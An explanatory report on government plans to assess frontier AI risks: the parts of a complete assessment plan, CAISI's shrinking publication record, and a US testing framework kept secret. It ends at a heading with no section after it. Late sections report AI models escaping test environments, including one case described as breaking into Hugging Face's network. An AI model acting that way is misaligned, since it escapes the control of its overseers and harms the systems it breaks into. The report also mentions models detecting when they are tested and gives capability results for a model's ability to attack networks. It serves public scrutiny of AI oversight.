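# Government transparency about plans to assess frontier AI risks

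## What an assessment plan contains and what publishing it means

An assessment plan is a government's statement of which AI risks and models it will assess, how, when, by whom and with what consequences. Governments have only recently needed such plans. In November 2023 the United Kingdom launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the first state body devoted to the safety of advanced AI. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States has a counterpart, CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center. Since November 2024 nine countries and the European Union have worked together on testing methods in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Testers at these bodies check, for example, whether a model would help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon.

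Governments differ in how much of this work they announce beforehand. AISI published its priorities within months of opening. The White House decided to keep its 2026 testing framework secret. The governance consultant De Mooy (2026) responded with *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, which sets out what any such framework should settle.

### Frontier AI, evaluations and thresholds

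Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write, program and answer questions in almost any field. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) set the threshold at models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". That threshold rises as the technology improves, and a model that met it in 2023 would fall well short now. A government that wants to test frontier AI therefore needs a more precise rule for which models count.

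An evaluation is a structured test of a model's capabilities or of its safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving harmful help. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described several methods. Testers can give the model a fixed set of questions and score the answers automatically. They can have experts attack the safeguards, which is called red-teaming. They can compare how well people carry out a harmful task with the model and with an ordinary web search. Or they can give the model tools such as a web browser and test what it can do on its own.

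Each method supports a different kind of claim. For example, AISI found that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023, which is evidence about what the models know. It does not show whether novices get further in a laboratory with a model than with a search engine, which requires comparing people who use each.

A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before a model is released, while the company can still delay the release or change the product. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI run such tests, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024. Early testing has a known weakness, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evaluation gap": performance in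 tests before release does not reliably predict what happens in real use, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. The UK government's *AI Security Institute frontier AI trends report factsheet* says that AISI tests leading models both before and after release.

A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a model falls under a rule or triggers a response. Lawmakers have mostly used the amount of computation in training to decide which models a rule covers. De Mooy cites thresholds of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in a 2026 federal bill and in California's SB 1047, and 10²⁵ in the EU AI Act. This measure is convenient because developers know it in advance, but it is a crude guide to danger. Further training that uses little computation can make a model much more capable without pushing it over the threshold.

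A government needs to define its threshold for triggering a response in terms of what the model can do. The UK government suggested a good test of the wording, which is that several observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has reached the threshold. "Completes ten of forty break-in exercises without human help" would pass that test, but "gives hackers significant help" would not.

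### The plan, the test materials, the results and the decisions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines an assessment plan, in computer security, as the objectives of an assessment and "a detailed roadmap of how to conduct such assessments". Someone who asks a government to publish its AI testing may want this plan, the test materials (the questions, answer keys, software and attack methods that testers use), the results (the scores and findings), or the decisions that officials or companies then make, such as whether to release the model.

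A NIST pilot from 2024 shows that a government agency can publish an assessment plan and its results without tying either to an official decision. *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) explained how NIST would test applications that run on language models. In one scenario, developers had to build a television expert that never reveals spoilers, which stood in for private or dangerous information. The public plan listed which risks NIST would study, who would do the testing and which outputs would count as failures. A separate report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, gave the results for seven applications from five organisations. The plan ruled out any use for oversight or certification, and NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* adds that the agency does not set thresholds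 for others to apply.

Governments can divide public from confidential material in other ways. For its AI Technology Evaluation, NIST (2026) published the overall plan and promised a public leaderboard with each model's name and scores, but it withholds the test data. NIST's *FAQs* add that it protects participants' submitted data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a US category for sensitive but not secret material. In 2024, the AI Safety Institute published its list of risks and its criteria for choosing models. It kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, committed to publishing only some results, and left responsibility for release decisions with the companies.

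Such splits are possible because the documents hold different information, and publishing them has different effects. A test question loses its value once it enters a model's training data, since the model can then score well from memory. To reduce this problem, called contamination, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends keeping questions or answers private. A detailed result may expose a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. A government can announce that it will test for a certain ability by a certain date without causing either problem. De Mooy points to export controls, where US officials have for decades published the technical limits that bring a product under the rules while keeping their methods of assessment classified. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) similarly says that evaluators in intelligence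 work and healthcare should still be able to share their general approach while protecting data and results.

The boundary is not always clear, though. The ARIA plan specified which outputs counted as failures, which did no harm because the secret was the ending of a television series. A cyber plan with the same level of detail might reveal part of the test.

Publishing a plan before testing begins, rather than alongside the results, also lets readers check whether the testers dropped an inconvenient test. Researchers in many fields preregister their studies, which means fixing the aims and methods before collecting data. The International Network considers it best practice to preregister AI evaluations and to have the planned experiments approved before testers set up the model.

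A government that wants to keep its plan private for a while can publish a hash of it, a transparency mechanism that *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes for non-public preregistrations. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, and changing a single letter in the file produces a different string. If the government publishes the hash before testing and the plan afterwards, anyone can confirm that officials did not rewrite the plan in between. Until the plan is published, the hash reveals nothing about its content.

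### The eight parts of a complete plan

De Mooy asks which models a review covers, how long it lasts and how it can end, who gets early access, how a developer can object, and what the public learns. A complete plan must also cover the testing itself, and it has eight parts in total.

In an assessment plan, the government names the harms it will look for and those it will leave out. In 2024 AISI listed misuse (chemical and biological capabilities, and cyberattacks), effects on society, systems that act autonomously, and the strength of safeguards. It acknowledged that other risks lay outside this initial agenda.

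*Models covered.* AISI could not test every model, so it chose models by estimated risk, considering how much computation went into training them and how widely available they would be. De Mooy asks for criteria precise enough that a developer can predict, before training ends, whether its model will be reviewed. The plan must also define when an updated model counts as a new one.

An assessment plan covers who will test the model and what access they will have. The UK government recommended using independent evaluators and giving them enough time, a version of the model without its safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further on extra data). An evaluator who sees only the finished product learns how well it refuses harmful requests, but little about what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

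An assessment plan should say when a model will be tested before release and when it will be tested again afterward. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, provides for government access for up to thirty days before release. De Mooy objects that the order does not say when this period starts, what justifies extending it or what happens when it ends. A plan should answer all three questions.

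*Methods and standards of evidence.* Evaluators need to define what they are measuring, how they will score it and how they will report uncertainty. They also need to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's real ability, for instance with better prompts. Too little effort can make a capable model look harmless. The International Network warns that tests can also overstate a model's ability, because models sometimes score highly by finding the answers online or exploiting a flaw in the test.

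*Consequences of a result.* Bengio and colleagues use the term "if-then commitments" for promises to take a stated action if a stated condition is met. De Mooy proposes a closed list of outcomes for government reviews: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length, or restriction under a named law. A government may also intend no consequence, as in the ARIA pilot, and a complete plan makes that clear.

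*Legal authority and means of challenge.* Companies need to know whether the government is relying on a statute or on their consent, and whether they may refuse. De Mooy wants a company that disputes a finding to receive a written explanation of the evidence and to be able to appeal to a different authority.

*Schedule for reporting and revision.* De Mooy calls for, at minimum, a yearly report on how many models were reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. Plans also go out of date. NIST revised the ARIA plan twice within three months of its first version and logged each change with its date at the front of the document.

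### An invented example

The plan below and its numbers are invented. A fictional agency, the Testing Office, wants to assess the cyber capabilities of new models. The office could publish every sentence in the plan.

| Part | Sentence in the invented plan |
|---|---|
| Risks covered | The Office will test whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software; it will not test for fraud or disinformation. |
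| Models covered | The plan applies to every general-purpose model that a company trains with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to each later version that the company releases under a new name or number. |
| Who assesses, and with what access | Six members of the Office's staff and one outside laboratory will test the model with its safeguards on and with them off. |
| Timing | Testing will begin when the company provides working access and will end within 21 days, before any public release. |
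| Methods and standards of evidence | Testers will set the model 40 unpublished break-in exercises, allow five attempts at each, and report the share it completes at least once, with a margin of error. |
| Consequences | If the model completes ten or more exercises without human help, the Office will ask the company to restrict it to vetted users until a second test. |
| Legal authority and challenge | Companies take part under a voluntary agreement and have ten days to ask an independent panel to review a finding. |
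| Reporting and revision | Each January the Office will publish the number of models it tested and the outcomes, and each July it will revise this plan and list the changes. |

The 40 exercises are test materials, and they stay in the Office. A model's score, such as 13 exercises completed, is a result. The request to restrict the model is a decision, and under a voluntary agreement the company could refuse it.

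### Four audiences

Publishing a plan means letting anyone read it without asking permission. A government can instead share it only with selected people, and the effects depend on who they are.

The public includes researchers, journalists and organisations that build on frontier models. A hospital that relies on one company's model could use the invented plan to prepare for a three-week wait or restricted access. A security researcher could object that 40 exercises are too few, or that fraud should be on the list. In January anyone could compare the Office's report with its promises, though none of these readers could judge whether the exercises are any good.

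Legislators who read a published plan could turn the voluntary agreement into a legal duty, pay for more testers, or question the head of the Office about a missed deadline. They can do some of this after a confidential briefing, but then they have trouble explaining their reasons to voters.

Outside experts with security clearance can examine material that the public cannot see. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, notes that CAISI and US national laboratories have used classified datasets to assess chemical and biological risks. In the invented case, cleared reviewers could try the exercises themselves and check that they resemble real attacks. Everyone else would have to trust the reviewers' verdict, because the reviewers could not show the evidence behind it.

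A plan is most immediately useful to the companies whose models are tested. They can use it to work out whether a model will qualify, set aside the 21 days and prepare a version without safeguards for the testers. AISI also uses its results to help them strengthen safeguards. But if a company had the test exercises, it could train its model to pass or fail them, and the score would no longer measure what the model can do.

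## The US testing center that stopped publishing its evaluations

CAISI has completed dozens of evaluations and published reports on a handful of models. In June 2026 White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations. It published assessments of three Chinese models over the next few months, but its last published reports devoted to American models appear to date from 2024.

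### From safety institute to standards center

The Commerce Department created the center, then called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 at President Biden's direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their major new models before and after release. In late 2024 NIST, the center's parent agency, announced joint pre-deployment testing with the UK's AISI. The two institutes published reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and on OpenAI's o1 in December, with results for biology, cyberattacks and software development.

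In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that national security had served as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The center would still evaluate commercial AI systems and check that they were secure. Its mission now also includes guarding against what NIST calls "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

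CAISI kept testing American models after the change, but it left the companies it tested to publish most of the details of its findings. In 2025 it worked with AISI to find security flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) is a three-paragraph notice that refers readers to the two companies' blog posts for the improvements that followed.

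CAISI wrote its own reports on Chinese models. Five days after that notice, it published an evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In November 2025 it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model was the most capable from China at its release but trailed the leading American ones. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had directed CAISI to study Chinese frontier models and publish evaluations "as appropriate". NIST's list of the center's news shows no report devoted to an American model after 2024.

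### The DeepSeek V4 evaluation

On May 1, 2026, CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own computers. CAISI tested it in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning, and mathematics, using benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), some of which are not public.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out roughly two months earlier. NIST reported that V4 performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. NIST's results therefore put DeepSeek about half a year further behind the American frontier than DeepSeek's own results do. This gap alone doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained on test questions, because a different mix of subjects could also explain it.

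CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model that competed best on cost, and found V4 more cost-efficient on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI published this result even though it was unwelcome for an administration that promotes American AI. A few days later, Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* summed up CAISI's DeepSeek work as showing poor accuracy, security and cost efficiency. Readers could see from the V4 report that the point about cost did not hold for the newest model.

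CAISI also charted the progress of Chinese and American models over time. The chart used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, according to a copy of the text posted as *Caisi states open models lag behind the American frontier*. CAISI fitted trend lines to the frontier models and marked a 95% confidence interval for each estimate, so readers could judge whether a difference between two models was larger than the uncertainty.

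CAISI has used an approach based on item response theory, a method from educational testing, to combine many benchmarks into one score. The method estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together, based on which models solved which tasks. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a later report on another Chinese model, explains that a gap of 400 points on the resulting scale means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points higher would solve it about 91% of the time (odds of 10 to 1), and a model 200 points higher would solve it about 76% of the time.

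The full GLM-5.2 report is 21 pages long and includes appendices on the benchmarks, the test setup and the scoring method. Outsiders can download an open-weight model, repeat the public benchmarks and compare their scores with CAISI's, although they have to trust CAISI's results on the private ones. They can't repeat any of the tests on an American model that its developer has not released. CAISI has published the least about these unreleased models, even though a government report would add the most there.

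### The May 2026 agreements and the forty evaluations

CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says they build on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to match Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. Axios described a sharp change in a White House that had prioritized rapid innovation to beat China.

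The agreements let CAISI test models in classified environments, and the companies provide versions with reduced or no safeguards. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed this, telling Nextgov/FCW that CAISI was the right part of government for such work. But the public had learned only who would do the testing, with what access and for which broad class of risk, which is less than a complete assessment plan would include. Nextgov/FCW's account doesn't mention a threshold, a reporting schedule or consequences for a bad result.

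In the same announcement, NIST said CAISI had "completed more than 40 such evaluations", some of them on advanced models that remained unreleased. Press coverage repeated the figure. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* also describes the evaluations as already completed, but neither source describes them as published. By then CAISI had issued at least five reports on named models or groups of models: the two joint reports of 2024, the two on DeepSeek and the one on Kimi K2 Thinking. One report can cover several evaluations, so the share that stayed private is unclear, but it was probably large even before anyone told CAISI to stop publishing.

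### The instruction to stop

On June 9, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews (relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The pause would last while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed a week earlier. The order puts other agencies in charge of a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities.

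The *Journal* connected the instruction with growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic had at first given Mythos only to selected organisations so they could look for security flaws. The *Journal*'s sources also described a contest over who should review models. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and the newspaper called the order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Security concerns and bureaucratic rivalry could both have led to the instruction, and anonymous accounts are not enough to tell how much each mattered.

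White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the *Journal* that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda. In the statement Gizmodo quotes, she neither confirmed the pause nor gave a reason for it. CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models internally and working with other parts of the government.

The pause lasts until officials have "implemented" the order, so it has no obvious end. Officials finished the order's testing framework in August, but in November the Associated Press still described the center as having stopped publishing its research.

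### The Kimi K3 findings and other reports after June

That description is too broad, because CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on July 17, less than six weeks after the *Journal*'s story. NIST rated the model's overall abilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2. NIST also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models in the comparison.

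Six days later CAISI and AISI reported on Moonshot AI's new model, Kimi K3. NIST posted the report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on its own website under both institutes' names and credited the charts to CAISI. The report came out a few days before Moonshot planned to make the model's weights available for download.

One of the testers' two main exercises was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It has 41 tasks based on recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model is given a known flaw and has to turn it into a working attack, with credit for each stage it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target machine. The most capable models reached that stage on an average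 of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The other exercise, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all the steps in one of ten attempts. Two of the best American or other closed-weight models had done so in six and seven of ten. NIST concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended business systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way into the network.

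The document also gives reasons for caution. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Because of Moonshot's hosting arrangements, the testers could run only some cyber tests. They estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, which left a wider margin of error than for other models. Because the testers stated the number of attempts, a reader can also calculate that one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The average step count is better evidence of the model's ability.

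CAISI published another assessment, of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, on September 17, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) of Anthropic note in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The center's reports on named models then looked like this:

| Published | Models | Developer's country |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, with AISI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | United States |
| December 2024, with AISI | o1 | United States |
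| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | China |
| Late 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | China |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China |
| *June 2026* | *Reported instruction to stop* | |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China |
| July 2026, with AISI | Kimi K3 | China |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | China |

Going by this list, the instruction had little visible effect, because CAISI had already stopped publishing its own reports on American models. Gizmodo did not mention an exemption for Chinese models. Either officials allowed exceptions, or the instruction was narrower than the press reported.

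The security argument also only partly fits this pattern. A public statement that Kimi K3's safeguards permit cyberattacks could help an attacker choose a tool. CAISI's defenders could reply that attackers can download an open-weight model and test it themselves, whereas a report on an unreleased American model might expose an unfixed weakness. That would justify delaying some findings, but it would not obviously justify withholding a report on a model that has been on sale for months.

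### Two letters from Congress

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and White House science director Michael Kratsios on June 26. He asked them to let CAISI continue its work and to allow publication of its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

Budd's main argument was about American competitiveness. AI companies already work with outside researchers and testing organisations, and all of them can build on published findings. CAISI's public reports had also compared Chinese models with American ones and warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. Budd accepted that the National Security Agency (NSA) should help protect critical infrastructure, and wanted it to work alongside CAISI.

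CAISI's July reports on Chinese models met part of this request, although nothing public shows that the letter prompted them. The argument about shared research applies equally to American models. But Senator Budd's office did not propose a test for what is too sensitive to release, so officials could release nothing about American models and still claim to be publishing all they could.

In an August letter to Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, complained about a narrower omission. The letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), cited reports that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The AI Action Plan had asked for research on this. The GLM-5.2 report is consistent with his complaint, since CAISI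 defined its scope as capabilities, security and safeguards. But the plan's words "as appropriate" leave the center room to decide what it publishes.

Khanna tied the omission to turmoil in the center's leadership. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the director's job in April after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Khanna thought this was dangerous at a time when Chinese models might be only three to six months behind American ones. He cited Kimi K3, which had reportedly escaped from a test environment onto the open internet in August.

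He asked Lutnick to explain the departures and the block on publishing, and to say whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. He also asked about reports that CAISI had removed documentation on its testing agreements with companies. The May announcement is missing from NIST's list of the center's news, though the list includes the DeepSeek V4 evaluation from the same month. A copy of the announcement survives in a NIST email bulletin.

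Khanna wanted answers by September 1. Few official explanations are public. When the Associated Press asked about the center in November, the White House did not respond to its specific questions and instead issued a general statement that mentioned a new "Super Intelligence Force" and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

### The center in November 2026

By then CAISI had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An executive order had required the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

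The center still had no permanent director, and its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Associated Press also reported, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

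Critics fear that the White House could politicise the center's work, and that staff might soften or bury findings that the technology industry dislikes. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make these decisions. Others think the center, a small office with no permanent head, could gain influence and perhaps money by working closely with the president's staff.

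The events of June support the critics' worry about publication. White House officials reportedly restricted the center's reports while it still answered to the Commerce Department, so its place in that department gave it little protection. A closer relationship would make such instructions easier to give and harder for outsiders to notice. The hope for more money is plausible for such a small agency, but ABC News reports no increase so far.

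For comparison, the Associated Press described how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national safety standards. Car buyers can look up how a particular model performed, but CAISI has published no recent equivalent for people choosing between American AI models.

The center still publishes advice on how others should test. In October NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, working with the NSA, issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents, as gHale (2026) reported in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*. On November 24 the center released a draft guide to measuring uplift, which is how much more people can do with a model's help than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites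 public comments until February 22, 2027.

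## The US testing framework that was finished but not published

White House officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing while they carried out Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order called for a voluntary framework through which companies could give the government early access to their most capable models. Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline and showed it to a group of technology companies. They have not shared it with anyone else, although nothing in the order makes it classified. Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from anonymous accounts in the press.

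### Testing tasks in earlier public orders

President Biden's administration had set out much of its testing work in public, naming an agency and a deadline for each task. The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), or Executive Order 14110, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety test results. Until the department chose its own definition, the published order applied this requirement to any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Commerce proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

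NIST did better on another task, which was to write guidelines for testing AI and managing its risks within 270 days. On the last day, July 26, 2024, it published a guide to the risks of generative AI and draft advice on preventing the misuse of powerful models. Anyone could comment on the draft, and NIST issued a second version in January 2025.

Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI set deadlines for secret work too. The AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, had 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The memorandum listed what the tests should look for, including help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. About eight weeks after the memorandum, the institute published the results of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1. The NSA had 120 days to develop classified tests of models' ability to support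 cyberattacks. The public therefore knew which agency had to build the classified tests, what they were for and when they were due, even though it would never see them.

Biden's officials did not publish everything. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, points out that NIST's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic didn't provide for public transparency about testing and didn't cover other frontier companies.

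### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump's order also sets public tasks and deadlines. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave three departments 60 days to carry out its testing provisions: the Treasury, Defense (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency). The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, only has to be consulted. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), a May draft had left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultation.

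The departments first had to develop a classified benchmarking process to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities". Section 3 does not mention biological or chemical weapons, which the 2024 memorandum had included. The departments also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", the order's term for a model the framework is meant to apply to.

The order is unclear about who sets the threshold. It directs the departments to determine it, but then assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. The director might therefore set the threshold, judge whether a particular model has reached it, or do both. Officials are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company is not guaranteed to learn what the threshold is.

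A company can't check its training run against a secret threshold, as it could with the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order. The Congressional Research Service compares covered models with technologies under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Its member countries publish their control lists.

The second job was to design the voluntary framework together with AI developers. It had to let a company do three things:

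- ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners", who would get early access so that they could strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

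The 30 days in the order come before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", though press accounts often describe them as a period before public release. A company could give the government access on September 1, its trusted partners access on October 1, and everyone else access in December, and the government would still have kept to its 30 days. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model before the public does, or say how officials should choose them.

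The 30 days were a compromise. BGR reports that the May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. Trump refused to sign an earlier version on May 21 because he didn't want to hinder America's lead over China, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The final clause of Section 3 states that the section does not authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new AI models. This gives companies limited protection, because the clause restricts only what officials can do under Section 3, and Section 5 preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company whose review lasted 40 days could complain but could not sue on the basis of the order.

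The Congressional Research Service also found that the order provides no new money and leaves unclear which organisations should build the benchmarks. It said reviews could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or 30 days is too short. It also warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would give attackers a new target. That risk is a good reason to protect what companies submit, but it has little bearing on whether the government can publish its procedures.

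### Who saw the framework

The finished document is titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated July 31, 2026. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that it was complete but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, and the official said the administration was now talking to "many more" companies. Policymakers and other observers had expected to read the framework because the order classifies the benchmarks but not the framework itself. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes the official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

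The White House held a staff-level meeting with companies the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies among the attendees, and *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) adds Google. Officials presented the text but did not let anyone scan or photograph it. A month later, participants were still essentially working from memory, according to sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

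At the meeting, officials told the companies that they would not release the framework. They also said they would hold a public event later in August to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The White House did not answer Semafor's questions about why it was withholding the framework. Forlini couldn't establish whether officials were concerned about national security, wanted to avoid input from outside experts or had some other motive.

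Companies that weren't invited learned nothing about the framework's contents. Nobody outside the process knew whether foreign governments, including US allies, could become trusted partners. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the European Union declined to comment and the United Kingdom didn't respond to its questions.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology with secret, voluntary rules. Keeping the rules secret discourages companies from volunteering, because they can't sensibly agree to a review without knowing its terms. People in the industry told Semafor that firms left out of the briefing might not take part for that reason.

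Although only a handful of companies build models at the frontier, a smaller company whose next model might reach it also needs to know the rules before it finishes training, while it can still plan for a review. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors and worried that it could turn out more arbitrary than anything under Biden.

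### What the press has reported about its contents

Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on August 4, gave the most detailed account, which came from people the White House had briefed. The table compares what they and later sources described with the public text of the order, for each of the eight parts of a complete assessment plan.

| Part of a plan | Executive Order 14409 | Press reports on the framework |
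|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Advanced cyber capabilities | "National security risks", with no clear definition |
| Models covered | Models that reach a classified threshold | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities, again with no clear definition |
| Who assesses, and with what access | The NSA director makes the determination after consulting other officials | Officials from several offices, with limits on staff access, high-security storage and detailed logs |
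| Timing | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Companies should submit versions as close to release as possible |
| Methods and standards of evidence | Classified benchmarks | No details |
| Consequences | None stated | No details |
| Legal authority and challenge | Voluntary, with no appeal process | Voluntary, with no details on appeals |
| Reporting and revision | Officials must "maintain" the benchmarks; no public reports required | No process for public reports of incidents |

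These reports rest on anonymous sources, most of whom saw the text briefly or heard about it from others, but their accounts agree on the main points. In September, sources still described the definition of a covered model as unsettled. One said the government was in effect telling companies that they would know a new frontier model when they were building one. That standard would fail the UK government's test, because observers could easily disagree about which models qualify.

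The framework applies only to closed models, whose developers do not release the parameters. Officials added a statement that nothing in it restricts open-weight models after release. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy argued in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that a voluntary process was never going to be suitable for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. According to Mitchell, officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models.

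As a result, the public can still read CAISI's reports on Chinese models but not the framework for closed models, which come mostly from American companies.

The missing process for reporting incidents became a public issue after OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation in July and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents with its own models. Companies in the European Union must report serious incidents with the most powerful models to regulators, but Congress has passed no equivalent law.

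The Hugging Face break-in also suggests that government reviews could come too late, because the models did the damage while OpenAI was still testing them. If companies submit models that are nearly ready for release, as officials reportedly asked them to, the government will see them only after much of the internal testing is over.

### The order to suspend two Anthropic models

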